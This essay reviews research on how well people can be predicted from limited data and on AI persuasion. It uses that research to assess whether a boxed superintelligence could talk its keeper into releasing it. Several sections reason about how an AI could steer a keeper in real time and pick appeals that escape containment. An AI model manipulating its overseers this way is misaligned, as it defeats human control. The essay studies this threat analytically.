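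Whole sentences are harder to predict. A predictor that got each word right 64% of the time, independently of the others, would get all of a ten-word sentence right about 1% of the time. Wyeth's suspicion therefore seems right for exact words, but most of the difficulty would remain even with years of data.

These figures are upper bounds calculated from Fano's inequality, not accuracies that a real predictor achieved. They assume that the remaining uncertainty is spread evenly over all the other words. It never is, so real accuracy given the same information would be lower. But the calculation includes only the information in the posts. A superintelligence that understood what a user was writing about and knew what had happened that day could exceed these bounds.

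### How lives turn out

The best evidence on how predictable important life events are comes from an American study that has followed thousands of children born around 2000 in 20 large cities. Hundreds of researchers used its data in the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition to predict six outcomes for the children and their families when the children were 15. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) focuses on one of these outcomes, the children's school grades.

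The competitors had 12,942 pieces of information about each child up to age nine, including family income, cognitive tests and teachers' reports. They could train their algorithms on 2,121 children whose grades they knew, and the organisers tested the predictions on other children. The score was R², which is 0 for predicting the average grade for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction. The best algorithm scored 0.19, so its typical error was still 90% as large as the error from predicting the average for everyone. The other five outcomes were also hard to predict.

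To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families. They chose many children whose grades had been much better or worse than the best algorithm predicted, and they didn't tell the main interviewer which were which.

Some prediction errors were caused by events after age nine, when the data ended. A girl called Bella in the study had a happy childhood, but her father died and she eventually dropped out of school. A boy called Charles attended an online school, and for one term he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. Nobody could have predicted that from his record at age nine. His average that term was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the algorithm had predicted 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother ended the arrangement.

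In other cases the cause already existed, but the survey had missed it or recorded it too coarsely. One example is the social network of a girl whom Lundberg and colleagues call Lola. They count all three kinds of cause as sources of irreducible error, because no algorithm could overcome them with the same information. They distinguish this from learning error, which arises when an algorithm fails to find the best prediction that the information allows.

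*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues that such error isn't fixed, because an outcome is unpredictable only relative to some set of information, and that researchers are steadily removing error that once looked irreducible. This matters for Wyeth's claim because an interviewer could have asked Lola about her friends, and that information could have reduced the error in her case. The error caused by the death of Bella's father remains irreducible for anyone predicting from her childhood.

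The score of 0.19 also doesn't separate irreducible error from learning error. The training data had six times as many variables as children, so even the best algorithm probably missed some real patterns. A superintelligence that already understood families might do considerably better with the same records, but we can't tell from the competition how much better.

A keeper's decision could be easier to predict than a school grade if the AI is predicting a reply that will come within minutes, because there is little time for a death or a change of school to affect it. But it could also be harder, because a few conversations would cover far less of a life than the survey did. A short list of extra questions seems unlikely to make up for this. In their interviews, Lundberg and colleagues found no small set of missing facts that would have greatly improved the predictions overall, although some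 facts seemed important for particular children.

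## How well have individuals been predicted from a few hours of data?

In some studies, relatives, statistical models or language models guess a particular person's answers. This is closer to a boxed AI's situation than predicting school grades is.

When a patient is too ill to choose a treatment, relatives have to guess what the patient would want. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of how accurate these guesses are. Researchers asked patients which treatments they would want for hypothetical illnesses, then asked the people who would decide for them to guess their answers. The guesses were right about 68% of the time. They were no better when the patient had picked the person for the role, or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes. If the choice is to accept or refuse a treatment, a coin toss would be right half the time, and always guessing the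 more popular option would do better. So knowing someone for years seems to help less than one might expect, though the relatives may have had the right information and used it badly.

In 2015, Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell compared how accurately people and a simple statistical model judged personality. Volunteers filled in a 100-question personality questionnaire, and the model estimated their scores from the pages they had "Liked" on Facebook. Its estimates correlated 0.56 with the volunteers' scores on average, compared with 0.49 for judgments by friends and family. The model matched the accuracy of a work colleague with about 10 Likes, a friend with 70, a family member with 150 and a spouse with 300. The method is now dated, since language models can read what people write instead of counting Likes. The task was relatively easy because a trait score averages many answers,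 and by the Spearman-Brown formula averages are more reliable than single answers.

### Two-hour interviews

The best-known attempt to predict people from what they say in conversation is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI voice interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked a fixed list of questions from an existing interview project and made up its own follow-up questions. For example, it asked people to tell the story of their lives and to say whether they or anyone close to them had ever been arrested. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words, compared with the 24,000 or so that a person would say in the earlier example of five one-hour conversations, so the interviews are well within what most people would call a few conversations.

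The participants then answered a 44-question personality questionnaire and the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, the questionnaire and the games.

To simulate a participant, the researchers put the transcript into a language model's prompt, told the model to imitate that person, and asked it the survey questions. A simulation like this, based on one person's data, is called a digital twin. Its answers also draw on what the model has learned about people in general. In *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the lead researcher Joon Sung Park compares a twin to a good friend, or perhaps a therapist,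 who can guess how someone would answer.

Park and colleagues removed survey questions that substantially repeated an interview question. Even so, participants state the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions in their interviews, usually while talking about something else. For another four in ten, the interviews contain evidence the model can reason from. For example, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably don't have a supervisor at work. For the other half, the model has little evidence except its knowledge of similar people.

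The original version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1000 People* (Park, 2024) reported a normalised accuracy of 85%, meaning that the twins matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later. The latest version repeats the work with Claude Opus 5.5, a leading AI model from Anthropic. Twins with the interview chose the same answer as their person 69.4% of the time, and people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, so the normalised accuracy was 87%. Twins that also had the person's answers to other survey questions were right 72.8% of the time (92% normalised). Twins with only demographic facts, such as age, race and politics, were right 60.4% of the time (76% normalised).

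### How much of the accuracy is about the person?

A normalised accuracy of 87% overstates how much the model has captured about an individual, because a predictor that can't tell one participant from another can already reach 75%. Always guessing the most common answer in the sample is right 59.3% of the time, and dividing that by 79.5% gives a normalised accuracy of 75%.

A more informative measure is how far a twin gets from the population baseline of 59.3% towards the test-retest figure of 79.5%. The demographic twins cover about 5% of that distance, the interview twins 50%, and the twins with both interview and survey answers 67%. Personality scores give a similar result. On a scale from 1 to 5, the twins with both kinds of data were wrong by 0.47 points on average. Guessing the sample average for everyone gave an average error of 0.65, and people differed from their own earlier scores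 by 0.30.

Test-retest consistency isn't a ceiling on accuracy either. Suppose someone answers yes to a question 80% of the time, with each answer independent of the last. They match their own earlier answer in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Always predicting yes is right in 80% of cases, so its normalised accuracy is 118%. Consistency can also be higher than the best possible accuracy, because people may remember and repeat their first answers, which raises consistency without making those first answers easier to predict. A superintelligence that knew everything relevant about each participant might therefore do somewhat better or worse than 79.5% on this survey.

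Accuracy is even harder to interpret when near misses earn partial credit. In the table below, five people rate a product from 1 to 5. One predictor guesses 4 for everybody. The other ranks the five people correctly but always guesses one point too low. An exact guess scores 1, and the score falls by 0.25 for each point of error, reaching 0 at the largest possible error of 4 points.

| Person | Actual rating | "4 for everyone" | "One point too low" |
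|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Chloe | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Dev | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Eva | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Accuracy | | 90% | 75% |
| Correlation with actual ratings | | 0 | 1 |

The first predictor uses no information about any individual, but it is more accurate because most people give similar ratings. Its guesses are all the same, so the correlation is technically undefined, but researchers usually count it as 0.

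For the Twin-2K-500 data set, published in 2025, Olivier Toubia and colleagues asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions each, in four rounds. The questions covered personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and well-known experiments on decision-making. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that digital twins built from these data were 71.7% accurate on questions the researchers had held back, about 88% of the rate at which participants matched their own earlier answers.

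Tianyi Peng, Toubia and colleagues then used the data for a mega-study of digital twins, with 19 new studies and 164 outcomes. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) summarises the results. The next table compares them with those from the General Social Survey.

| What the predictor had | Accuracy, General Social Survey | Accuracy, mega-study |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and guessed at random | 35% | 62.9% |
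| No data about the person | 59.3% | 73.4% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 74.6% |
| All the personal data | 72.8% | 74.8% |

The two columns use different scoring. The mega-study gives partial credit for near misses, so even random guesses score 62.9%. In the mega-study's "no data" condition, a language model answered without any description of a person, whereas the corresponding survey figure comes from always choosing the most common answer.

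In the mega-study, some 500 answers from each person added 1.4 percentage points to what the model achieved with no personal data, and 0.2 points to what it achieved with demographics. The 0.2-point difference could easily be due to chance. For a typical outcome, the twins' answers correlated at 0.197 with those of the real people, which accounts for about 4% of the variance between people (0.197²). Even the best predictor based on that correlation would reduce the typical error by only 2% compared with guessing the average.

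The correlation of 0.197 is low partly because one answer to one question is a noisy measure of a person. Even a perfect measure of a person's stable tendency would correlate with a single answer only as strongly as the square root of that answer's reliability. If the reliability were 0.14, like the consistency of the boys at Newcomb's summer camp, the highest possible correlation would be 0.37, and 0.197 would be about half of that. The mega-study's outcomes may well have been more reliable, which would raise the highest possible correlation.

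The twins also differed from one another less than people do, on 154 of the 164 outcomes. *Mitigating identity essentialism in LLM agents with longitudinal life trajectories* (2026) describes a related fault in simulated people built from fixed profiles. Their answers differ too much between demographic groups and too little within them, which suggests that the model treats a group's average as a fact about each member. A predictor that does this will be worst at predicting people who are unusual for their group.

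Park and colleagues tested for the same fault by comparing each twin with a generic simulation that had no information about any individual. The twins built from demographics agreed with the generic simulation 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. The twins built from interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the real person 73%, which shows that they did contain information about individuals.

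The two projects most likely disagree because they asked about different things. An interview about someone's life, family and politics is good evidence about their political and social attitudes, which make up much of what the General Social Survey measures. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, suggest that part of the interview study's gain may come from this overlap. The overlap is a problem for a fair test, but a boxed AI could take advantage of it by choosing to talk about subjects close to the one it cared about. However, the mega-study suggests that even hundreds of answers on one subject may be of little help in predicting answers on another.

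### How accuracy grows with data

Most of these comparisons are between no personal data and a lot of it. To test Wyeth's claim, we need to know how accurate predictions are with amounts in between.

Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, which left the equivalent of 24 minutes. Accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so a fifth of the interview provided about three quarters of the improvement over guessing the most common answer. When they replaced the interviews with bullet-point summaries, which removed each person's way of speaking, accuracy was still 68.7%. This means most of the useful information was in a modest number of facts and opinions.

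This is probably the best evidence against Wyeth's claim as it applies to attitudes. A 24-minute conversation might do worse, though, because the random fifth included pieces from throughout a two-hour interview, and a real conversation of that length would have to leave out most of the subjects.

Kinzinger and Hartmann varied the amount of data more systematically. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed the same households since 1984, and built twins of 500 people from their answers in the 2023 round and some biographical data. Each twin answered 183 other questions. The researchers started with 38 demographic facts and then added four batches of 182 answers. They repeated this with three models and two ways of presenting the data, both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the results for Qwen 3 with the original questions and answers in its prompt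 and no step-by-step reasoning.

| Facts and answers about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65–66% | 0 |
| 38 | 70.6% | 0.27 |
| 220 | 70.6% | 0.25 |
| 402 | 73.2% | 0.35 |
| 584 | 75.4% | 0.43 |
| 766 | 76.2% | 0.50 |

The first 38 facts raised accuracy by 4.2 points, and all 766 raised it by 10.8, so about 5% of the facts produced almost 40% of the gain in accuracy. Correlation rose later and by more, as one would expect if the early facts mostly place a person in a group and the later ones distinguish that person from others in the group.

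The gain was also largest on the questions where the population baseline was weakest. Kinzinger and Hartmann divided the questions into three equal groups by how well the model answered them with no personal data. Going from 38 facts to 766 raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the hardest third but only 2.2 points on the easiest third, where the model was already close to 90%.

They expected some answers to be more useful than others, so they started with the questions whose answers varied most. This worked no better than adding questions in random order. A question can divide people evenly and still be useless for the prediction, like the earlier question about whether someone was born on an even-numbered day.

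This study tested predictions about people's circumstances more than about their characters. Only about 4% of the 183 test questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. Many more were about migration, housing, work and income, where one fact often follows from others. For example, if someone has said they rent a flat in a large building, their answers to several questions about their house and garden are easy to predict.

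Results from everyday text are less encouraging. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) used Facebook posts by 125 people, typically fewer than 1,000 words per person. The posts come from the still-public part of the data collected by Stillwell and Kosinski's Facebook app. Four language models read a person's posts and then filled in a 60-question personality questionnaire as that person. For comparison, the models also filled in the questionnaire without reading any posts, and the researchers drew random scores from the distribution in an earlier sample of more than 130,000 internet users.

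The models often beat the random scores, but that is an easy test. If scores follow a bell curve, a random draw is wrong by about 1.4 times as much, on average, as a guess of the population average. Comparing the predictions with the answers models gave without reading the posts is more informative. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was wrong by 0.50 points on openness to experience after reading the posts, while two much smaller models were wrong by only 0.47 points without reading any. GPT-4's errors were also very uneven, at about 0.2 points for the most open quarter of people and about 1.1 points for the least open quarter, as one would expect from a model that rates nearly everyone as open.

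As Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models more of a person's posts, the errors sometimes fell, sometimes rose and sometimes stayed about the same. They tested this on only the six longest texts for GPT-4, and on a single text when comparing all four models. That is enough to show that more text doesn't always help, but not to measure how much it helps on average.

Another of their experiments suggests that too little data was only part of the problem. They gave the models a person's actual personality scores and asked them to fill in the questionnaire accordingly. Three of the four models still often drifted towards average answers for people with unusual scores, and GPT-4 was convincing mainly on extraversion and neuroticism. The prompt contained the information the models needed, so missing information can't explain these errors.

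### Does a better conversation help?

An adaptive interview might reveal more than a fixed list of questions, because a skilled interviewer follows up on interesting answers. Deng and colleagues tested this by interviewing American homeowners about buying windows and doors. An AI interviewer that could ask follow-up questions spoke with 139 of them, and another 154 recorded answers to fixed questions. Each person's twin then predicted how that person would rate two advertising letters and two commercials, and rank some advertising claims.

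The adaptive interviews produced 952 words per person on average and the fixed ones 609. They also uncovered more of what customers wanted. In samples of 24 interviews, the adaptive ones revealed about 112 distinct needs and the fixed ones about 76. But the twins' predictions were equally good:

| What the twins had | Accuracy on ratings, adaptive group | Accuracy on ratings, fixed group |
|---|---|---|
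| Demographic facts | 73.1% | 72.6% |
| Interview and personality scales as well | 74.3% | 74.2% |

Both kinds of interview improved on demographics by less than two points, and the improvement in the adaptive group could be due to chance.

This is consistent with the earlier conclusion that well-chosen questions reduce the data needed, because the interviewer chose its questions to cover a list of topics in depth, not to help with the later predictions. None of those topics was about reactions to advertisements. Extra detail about how someone chose a window installer may add to what is known about that person without helping to predict which commercial they will like.

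In further support of this explanation, when Deng and colleagues added a person's response to one commercial or letter, predictions of that person's ratings of the other improved. The twins also did better on questions where the interview already contained the reasons the person later gave. A boxed AI would presumably learn more about how a keeper responds to requests by making one small request than by hearing an hour of stories about the keeper's childhood.

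### Average effects and individual differences

A model can predict how people react on average without knowing who will react more strongly than others. Wang and colleagues measured the two separately in 12 decision-making experiments from Twin-2K-500. Each experiment compared two groups, for instance people who read the same choice in different words. The researchers first compared the average difference between the groups with the same difference among the twins. Then they subtracted each group's average from its members' answers, did the same for the twins, and correlated what was left. If T is the group, Y a person's answer and Ŷ the twin's, this is

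ρ = Corr(Y − E[Y | T], Ŷ − E[Ŷ | T]).

In the wording experiment, the change in wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94. The twins look successful on these averages alone, but their answers gave essentially no information about which people were above or below their group's average (ρ = 0.003). Across the experiments, the median ρ was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, in an experiment where the twins' average reaction went in the wrong direction.

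The researchers also asked whether twins could make up for the missing participants in a study that had recruited only 90% of the people it needed. Twins can reduce the variance of the result by at most a fraction ρ², so they would need a ρ of at least √0.1, or about 0.32. In all 12 experiments, ρ was lower than this.

Park and colleagues also found that the relative sizes of average effects were easier to predict than their absolute sizes. Across their five experiments, the effects among twins with interview and survey data correlated 0.92 with the effects among people, but were typically about five times too large. Five experiments are few, but a system that used such a model to plan how to influence people might rank its options correctly while greatly overestimating how well they would work.

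### Would a stronger model do better?

The twins in the 12 experiments ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and most of the other studies used small or old models too. Di Cursi and colleagues used GPT-4 and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that newer ones may do better. Kinzinger and Hartmann used three models that fit on a single graphics processor, because the licence for the German data rules out sending the data to a commercial provider. Deng and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model, and repeated part of the work with GPT-5 mini. The weak results of these studies are therefore poor evidence about what a superintelligence could learn from the same data.

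Wang and colleagues also tested stronger models on a study in which Democrats and Republicans rated each other's party and guessed how the other side would rate theirs. They expected this to be an easier test because such answers depend heavily on party membership. The average ρ rose from 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini to 0.22 for GPT-5.4. It also rose in the Llama family, from 0.02 to 0.11, but fell slightly in the Qwen family. Predictions remained weak with the stronger models, but the models apparently worked from short profiles of the participants, which may not have contained much more useful information.

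Only the interview study combines a leading model with hours of data about each person. Given the same interviews and survey answers, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 72.8% of the time on the General Social Survey, and Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open model, was right 69.0% of the time. After training on how other participants had answered the same questions, the smaller model reached 75.2% for people it had not seen. Learning how other people's answers fit together therefore helped more than using the stronger model. Data about the person still mattered, because with the same training but only demographic facts, the smaller model reached just 62.2%.

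The trained model's accuracy of 75.2% was nearly four fifths of the way from the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer to the rate at which participants matched their own earlier answers. A superintelligence may have little room to do better on that survey. Its advantage could be larger on new questions, where it couldn't learn from a thousand other people's answers.

Present models also leave information in the data unused. When Kinzinger and Hartmann let Qwen 3 reason step by step before answering, the correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.59 with the same 766 facts and answers. Another model's accuracy was almost 10 points lower when it was given a condensed description instead of the original questions and answers. One such description stated only that a woman did not react with annoyance when others took her attention away, although she had chosen the lowest of six possible answers.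 Part of the error in all these studies is therefore learning error, which a better learner could remove without more data from the person.

### From answers to behaviour

Wyeth's claim covers what a person will say and do. Nearly all the evidence so far is about choosing an answer from a short list, which is a small part of each.

The closest evidence on free speech comes from the advertising study, in which people and their twins also explained their reactions in their own words. Deng and colleagues measured how similar the explanations were in meaning, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Twins given only demographic facts scored 0.72 to 0.73, and twins given the interview scored 0.74 to 0.76. These scores are little evidence of how well a twin predicts the individual, because two people who comment on the same commercial will say similar things. The scores also don't measure whether the twins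 used the same words. Deng and colleagues also found that people often reacted quickly and intuitively to the pictures and videos, while the twins gave more deliberate reasons.

Real behaviour was harder to predict than attitudes. In the economic games, Park and colleagues' participants made choices that affected how much money they took home, such as how much to give a stranger or whether to trust a partner with their money. The average errors, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows.

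| Prediction of a participant's choices | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.39 |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| Average choice of all participants | 0.28 |
| Twin with demographic facts | 0.27 |
| The participant's own choice two weeks later | 0.21 |

Two hours of interview and a long list of survey answers did not improve the predictions. The twins tended to make the choice that earned the most money, which people often don't do. Training the smaller model on other participants' choices reduced its error to 0.24, but it did so by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone, like the predictor in the earlier table that always guesses 4.

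The participants' own choices were fairly stable, so irreducible error can't explain the failure. Something about these people would have helped to predict their choices, but either the interviews didn't contain it or the model didn't extract it. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and what they value, but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. If so, the missing data are observations of similar choices, and a longer interview of the same kind would add little.

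All the participants in these studies were also volunteers, and most had no obvious reason to mislead the researchers. They answered the test questions alone, with nobody arguing with them. None of these studies tested predictions about someone who is guarding against the predictor, as a keeper who knows that the AI wants to get out would be. The decision to open the box would also have real consequences, so the games are a closer comparison than the survey, although they involved only small sums of money.

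## Does influencing a person require an accurate model of them?

Digital twins did no better than the average choice at predicting what particular people would do with real money. This result is reassuring about AI persuasion only if a persuader has to predict people accurately. In one of the two replies to Wyeth, the LessWrong user CstineSublime argued that a superintelligence could influence people without accurate models of them, because marketers already do so with crude psychological profiles.

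CstineSublime gave social media feeds as an example of influence without an accurate model of the person. People call TikTok and Facebook addictive, but in CstineSublime's experience their algorithms make little use of what users say about themselves. The algorithms rely on simple measurements such as likes, shares and viewing time, and video makers follow formulas with wide appeal. CstineSublime expected a superintelligence to go much further and tailor its psychological tactics to the individual, still without an accurate model.

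CstineSublime noted that marketers can accept large errors because they work at scale. An advert that persuades 2% of a million viewers persuades 20,000 people, but the same advert shown to one person would have a 98% chance of failing. Feeds also record thousands of reactions from each user, far more than an AI would see in a few conversations. The comparison therefore shows that crude models are enough to influence many people, while Wyeth's claim is about one person in a conversation. Whether the reply applies to that case depends on how much knowledge of an individual adds to knowledge of what works on people in general.

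### Three messages

Suppose a health department has three messages encouraging people to get vaccinated. Message A would persuade 30% of people, B 25% and C 20%. Whether one message works on a person is independent of whether the others do.

If the department knows nothing about individuals and sends each person one message, it does best by sending everyone A, which persuades 30%. If it knows exactly which messages work on whom, it fails only with people whom no message would persuade. They make up 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 42% of the population, so it persuades the other 58%. But if a failed message does no harm, the department can also persuade 58% with no knowledge of individuals, by sending everyone all three messages.

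When the department can send only one message, the value of its knowledge about individuals is

E[maxₐ p(a | x)] − maxₐ E[p(a | x)],

where x is what it knows about a person and p(a | x) is the chance that message a works on someone with those characteristics. The first term is the success rate when it picks the best message for each person, and the second is the rate when it picks one message for everybody. Perfect knowledge is worth 28 percentage points here.

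A profile is usually far from perfect. Suppose it predicts separately for each message whether that message would persuade a person, and is right 80% of the time, both for people the message would persuade and for people it wouldn't. Choosing the most promising message for each person would then persuade 46% of people. With a profile that is right 60% of the time, it would persuade only 33%.

| What the department does | People persuaded |
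|---|---|
| Sends A to everyone | 30% |
| Sends one message each, using a profile that is right 60% of the time | 33% |
| Sends one message each, using a profile that is right 80% of the time | 46% |
| Sends one message each, with perfect knowledge | 58% |
| Sends everyone all three, and failures do no harm | 58% |
| Sends everyone all three, and each failure halves the chances of later messages | 42% |
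| Sends everyone all three, but people stop reading after one failure | 30% |

In the last two rows, failures make people wary. The department with perfect knowledge still persuades 58%, because it never sends a persuadable person the wrong message. Its knowledge therefore adds nothing to the share it persuades when failures are harmless, 16 percentage points when each failure halves the chance that later messages succeed, and the full 28 points when a single failure ends the exchange.

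The value of knowing each person also depends on whether different messages persuade different people. If A worked on everyone whom B or C would persuade, perfect knowledge would add nothing, because sending A to everyone would already persuade them all. If no two messages worked on the same person, perfect knowledge would persuade 75%. A persuader benefits from knowing which message suits someone best, and a model could predict perfectly who will give in without helping with that choice. A model that is very bad at predicting someone's words could still help the persuader choose which of two appeals to try first.

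### Steering instead of forecasting

The health department has to choose its messages in advance, but a persuader in a conversation can read each reply before deciding what to say next. The persuader's task therefore depends more on adjusting to replies than on predicting them.

The LessWrong debate about pinball centered on this difference. Chaos makes a ball's path between three disks unpredictable after about 12 bounces. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) inferred that this limits skill, because a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that consistently does well. He also explained that experts still score highly by catching the ball with the flippers and sending it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. This keeps the ball away from the regions where its motion is chaotic.

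Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* thought the experts' success refuted the inference. The calculation applies to a ball that nobody touches, so it doesn't limit how long a player can keep the ball in play. One reviewer accepted the mathematics but said that how hard something is to predict is unrelated to how hard it is to control. That goes too far, since a player who couldn't predict the ball even a moment ahead could hardly aim it. The longest critical reply gives a better account, in which faster control, better prediction and more powerful intervention can substitute for one another.

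Some arithmetic shows how speed can substitute for prediction. Suppose a camera locates the ball to within 1 millimetre. Because the error grows fivefold at each bounce, a forecast from that measurement is off by as much as 5 millimetres after one bounce and 25 after two, which is more than the radius of a disk. Now suppose the player can measure the ball again after every bounce and nudge it back on course. The error grows from 1 millimetre to 5, the player corrects it, and the same thing happens at the next bounce. After n bounces, an initial error e has become

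5ⁿe without correction, but only 5e with it.

The player only has to predict one bounce ahead. Each new measurement needs to restore only the 2.3 bits of precision lost in the last bounce.

The long reply gives the real example of an experimental fusion reactor, where the hot gas is chaotic and would disperse within milliseconds, but fast and fairly simple control systems hold it in place. Similarly, a robot can win at rock-paper-scissors without a theory of its opponent's mind by using a high-speed camera to see which shape the opponent's hand is forming. Sometimes control doesn't even require measurement; *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* mentions that a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another), which is chaotic, stays predictably upright when vibrated fast enough.

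In a conversation about opening the box, an AI likewise wouldn't need to predict whether the keeper will object that release is dangerous or that it isn't their decision to make. It could wait for the objection and answer it. A commenter on a companion essay from AI Impacts similarly argued that an AI that only answers questions could still act on the world by choosing answers that lead people to further its aims.

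But a keeper is harder to steer than a ball. The player can see where the ball is, while the AI sees only what the keeper types. A keeper can sound friendly while becoming more suspicious, and the AI would then correct the wrong error. Even if it noticed the suspicion, it might have nothing to say that would reduce it. Feedback also comes too late to help if one clumsy argument makes the keeper end the conversation, just as a player can't save a ball that has slipped between the flippers. *Security Mindset Hacking Pinball High Scores*, another LessWrong post, argues that how often an intelligent system will break into something imperfectly secure depends heavily on the consequences of a failed attempt.

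Control also requires some power over the outcome. A commenter who defended Heninger observed that even a perfect Go player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones. Wyeth made a similar point about Kasparov playing with half his pieces missing. Another commenter replied that an AI "doesn't need to beat physics, it just needs to beat humans".

### How much a profile adds

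Experiments on persuasion by language models have measured what personal information adds, with results that at first seem to conflict.

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), 820 Americans took part in online debates of about ten minutes on questions such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. Each participant argued for a randomly assigned side against another participant or GPT-4. In some debates, one side could see the other's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

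When GPT-4 had personal information about the people it debated, their odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards were 81.7% higher (95% confidence interval 26.3% to 161.4%) than for people who debated a human without such information. When GPT-4 lacked the information, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If half of the people who debated a human without the information had moved towards their opponent's view, 65% would have done so against GPT-4 with the information and 55% against GPT-4 without it. Human debaters gained no detectable advantage from the same information.

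Both figures compare GPT-4 with humans, so neither measures how much the profile helped. Dividing one odds ratio by the other (1.817/1.213) suggests that the profile increased GPT-4's odds of success by about 50%. But each of the two GPT-4 conditions had only 150 debates, and a rough calculation from the reported uncertainties suggests that the difference is borderline statistically significant.

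*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 76,977 British adults. Each talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared these scores with the ratings of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

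They tried three ways of personalising the arguments. One was to put the person's initial opinion, and their reasons for it, in the model's prompt. Another was to train the model on earlier persuasive conversations together with the listeners' opinions, reasons and nine demographic and political facts. In the most elaborate version, a second model used all this information to choose, from a dozen or more possible replies, the one most likely to persuade that person. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Other changes mattered more:

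| Change | Points of persuasion added |
|---|---|
| Using personal information about the listener | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computation to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Having a model pick the most promising of several replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
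| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

The average condition moved opinions by 9.4 points, more than twenty times the effect of personalisation. Two strategies that seem likely to benefit from understanding the listener were each less persuasive than simply instructing the model to be as persuasive as it could. These were moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which involves asking about people's experiences and listening without judgment.

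Chance may explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and Salvi's, because Salvi and colleagues had few debates in each condition. The results are also hard to compare because some are reported as odds and others as average shifts on a 100-point scale. Salvi and colleagues describe mixed results in earlier research too. Personalised ChatGPT messages were clearly more influential in one study and slightly more persuasive in another. In a third, personal data did not make GPT-4 significantly more persuasive.

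The formats may also have mattered. GPT-4 had only an opening statement, a rebuttal and a conclusion to persuade its opponent. The conversations in the 2025 experiments averaged seven turns, and some of the models had instructions to give as many facts as possible. A persuader with room for only a few arguments has to choose ones that suit the person, which is less necessary when it can make dozens. This would explain why a profile helped more in the debates, but neither study tested it.

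The 0.43-point figure also doesn't measure what an accurate model of a person would add. Even the models without a profile could read the person's replies, so the figure covers only what the profile added to whatever the models learned in the conversation. Some of the 2.94-point advantage of conversation over a written message may come from responding to the individual, though a conversation also has room for more facts. The profiles were also crude. In Park and colleagues' survey, demographic facts raised prediction accuracy by only about one percentage point over the population baseline. A profile that contains so little information about a person resembles the one in the vaccination example that was right 60% of the time and added 3 of a possible 28 points.

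### Persuading better than experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether a crude model of the listener leaves an AI less persuasive than a skilled human. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants talked by text with a human or with one of several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, without being told which. In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued about ten British policy questions. The table gives the average shift in opinion on a 100-point scale, relative to people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

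| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues themselves, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. After this coaching, they shifted opinions by 9.7 points, the best human result, but the AI's shift was still 4.1 points larger.

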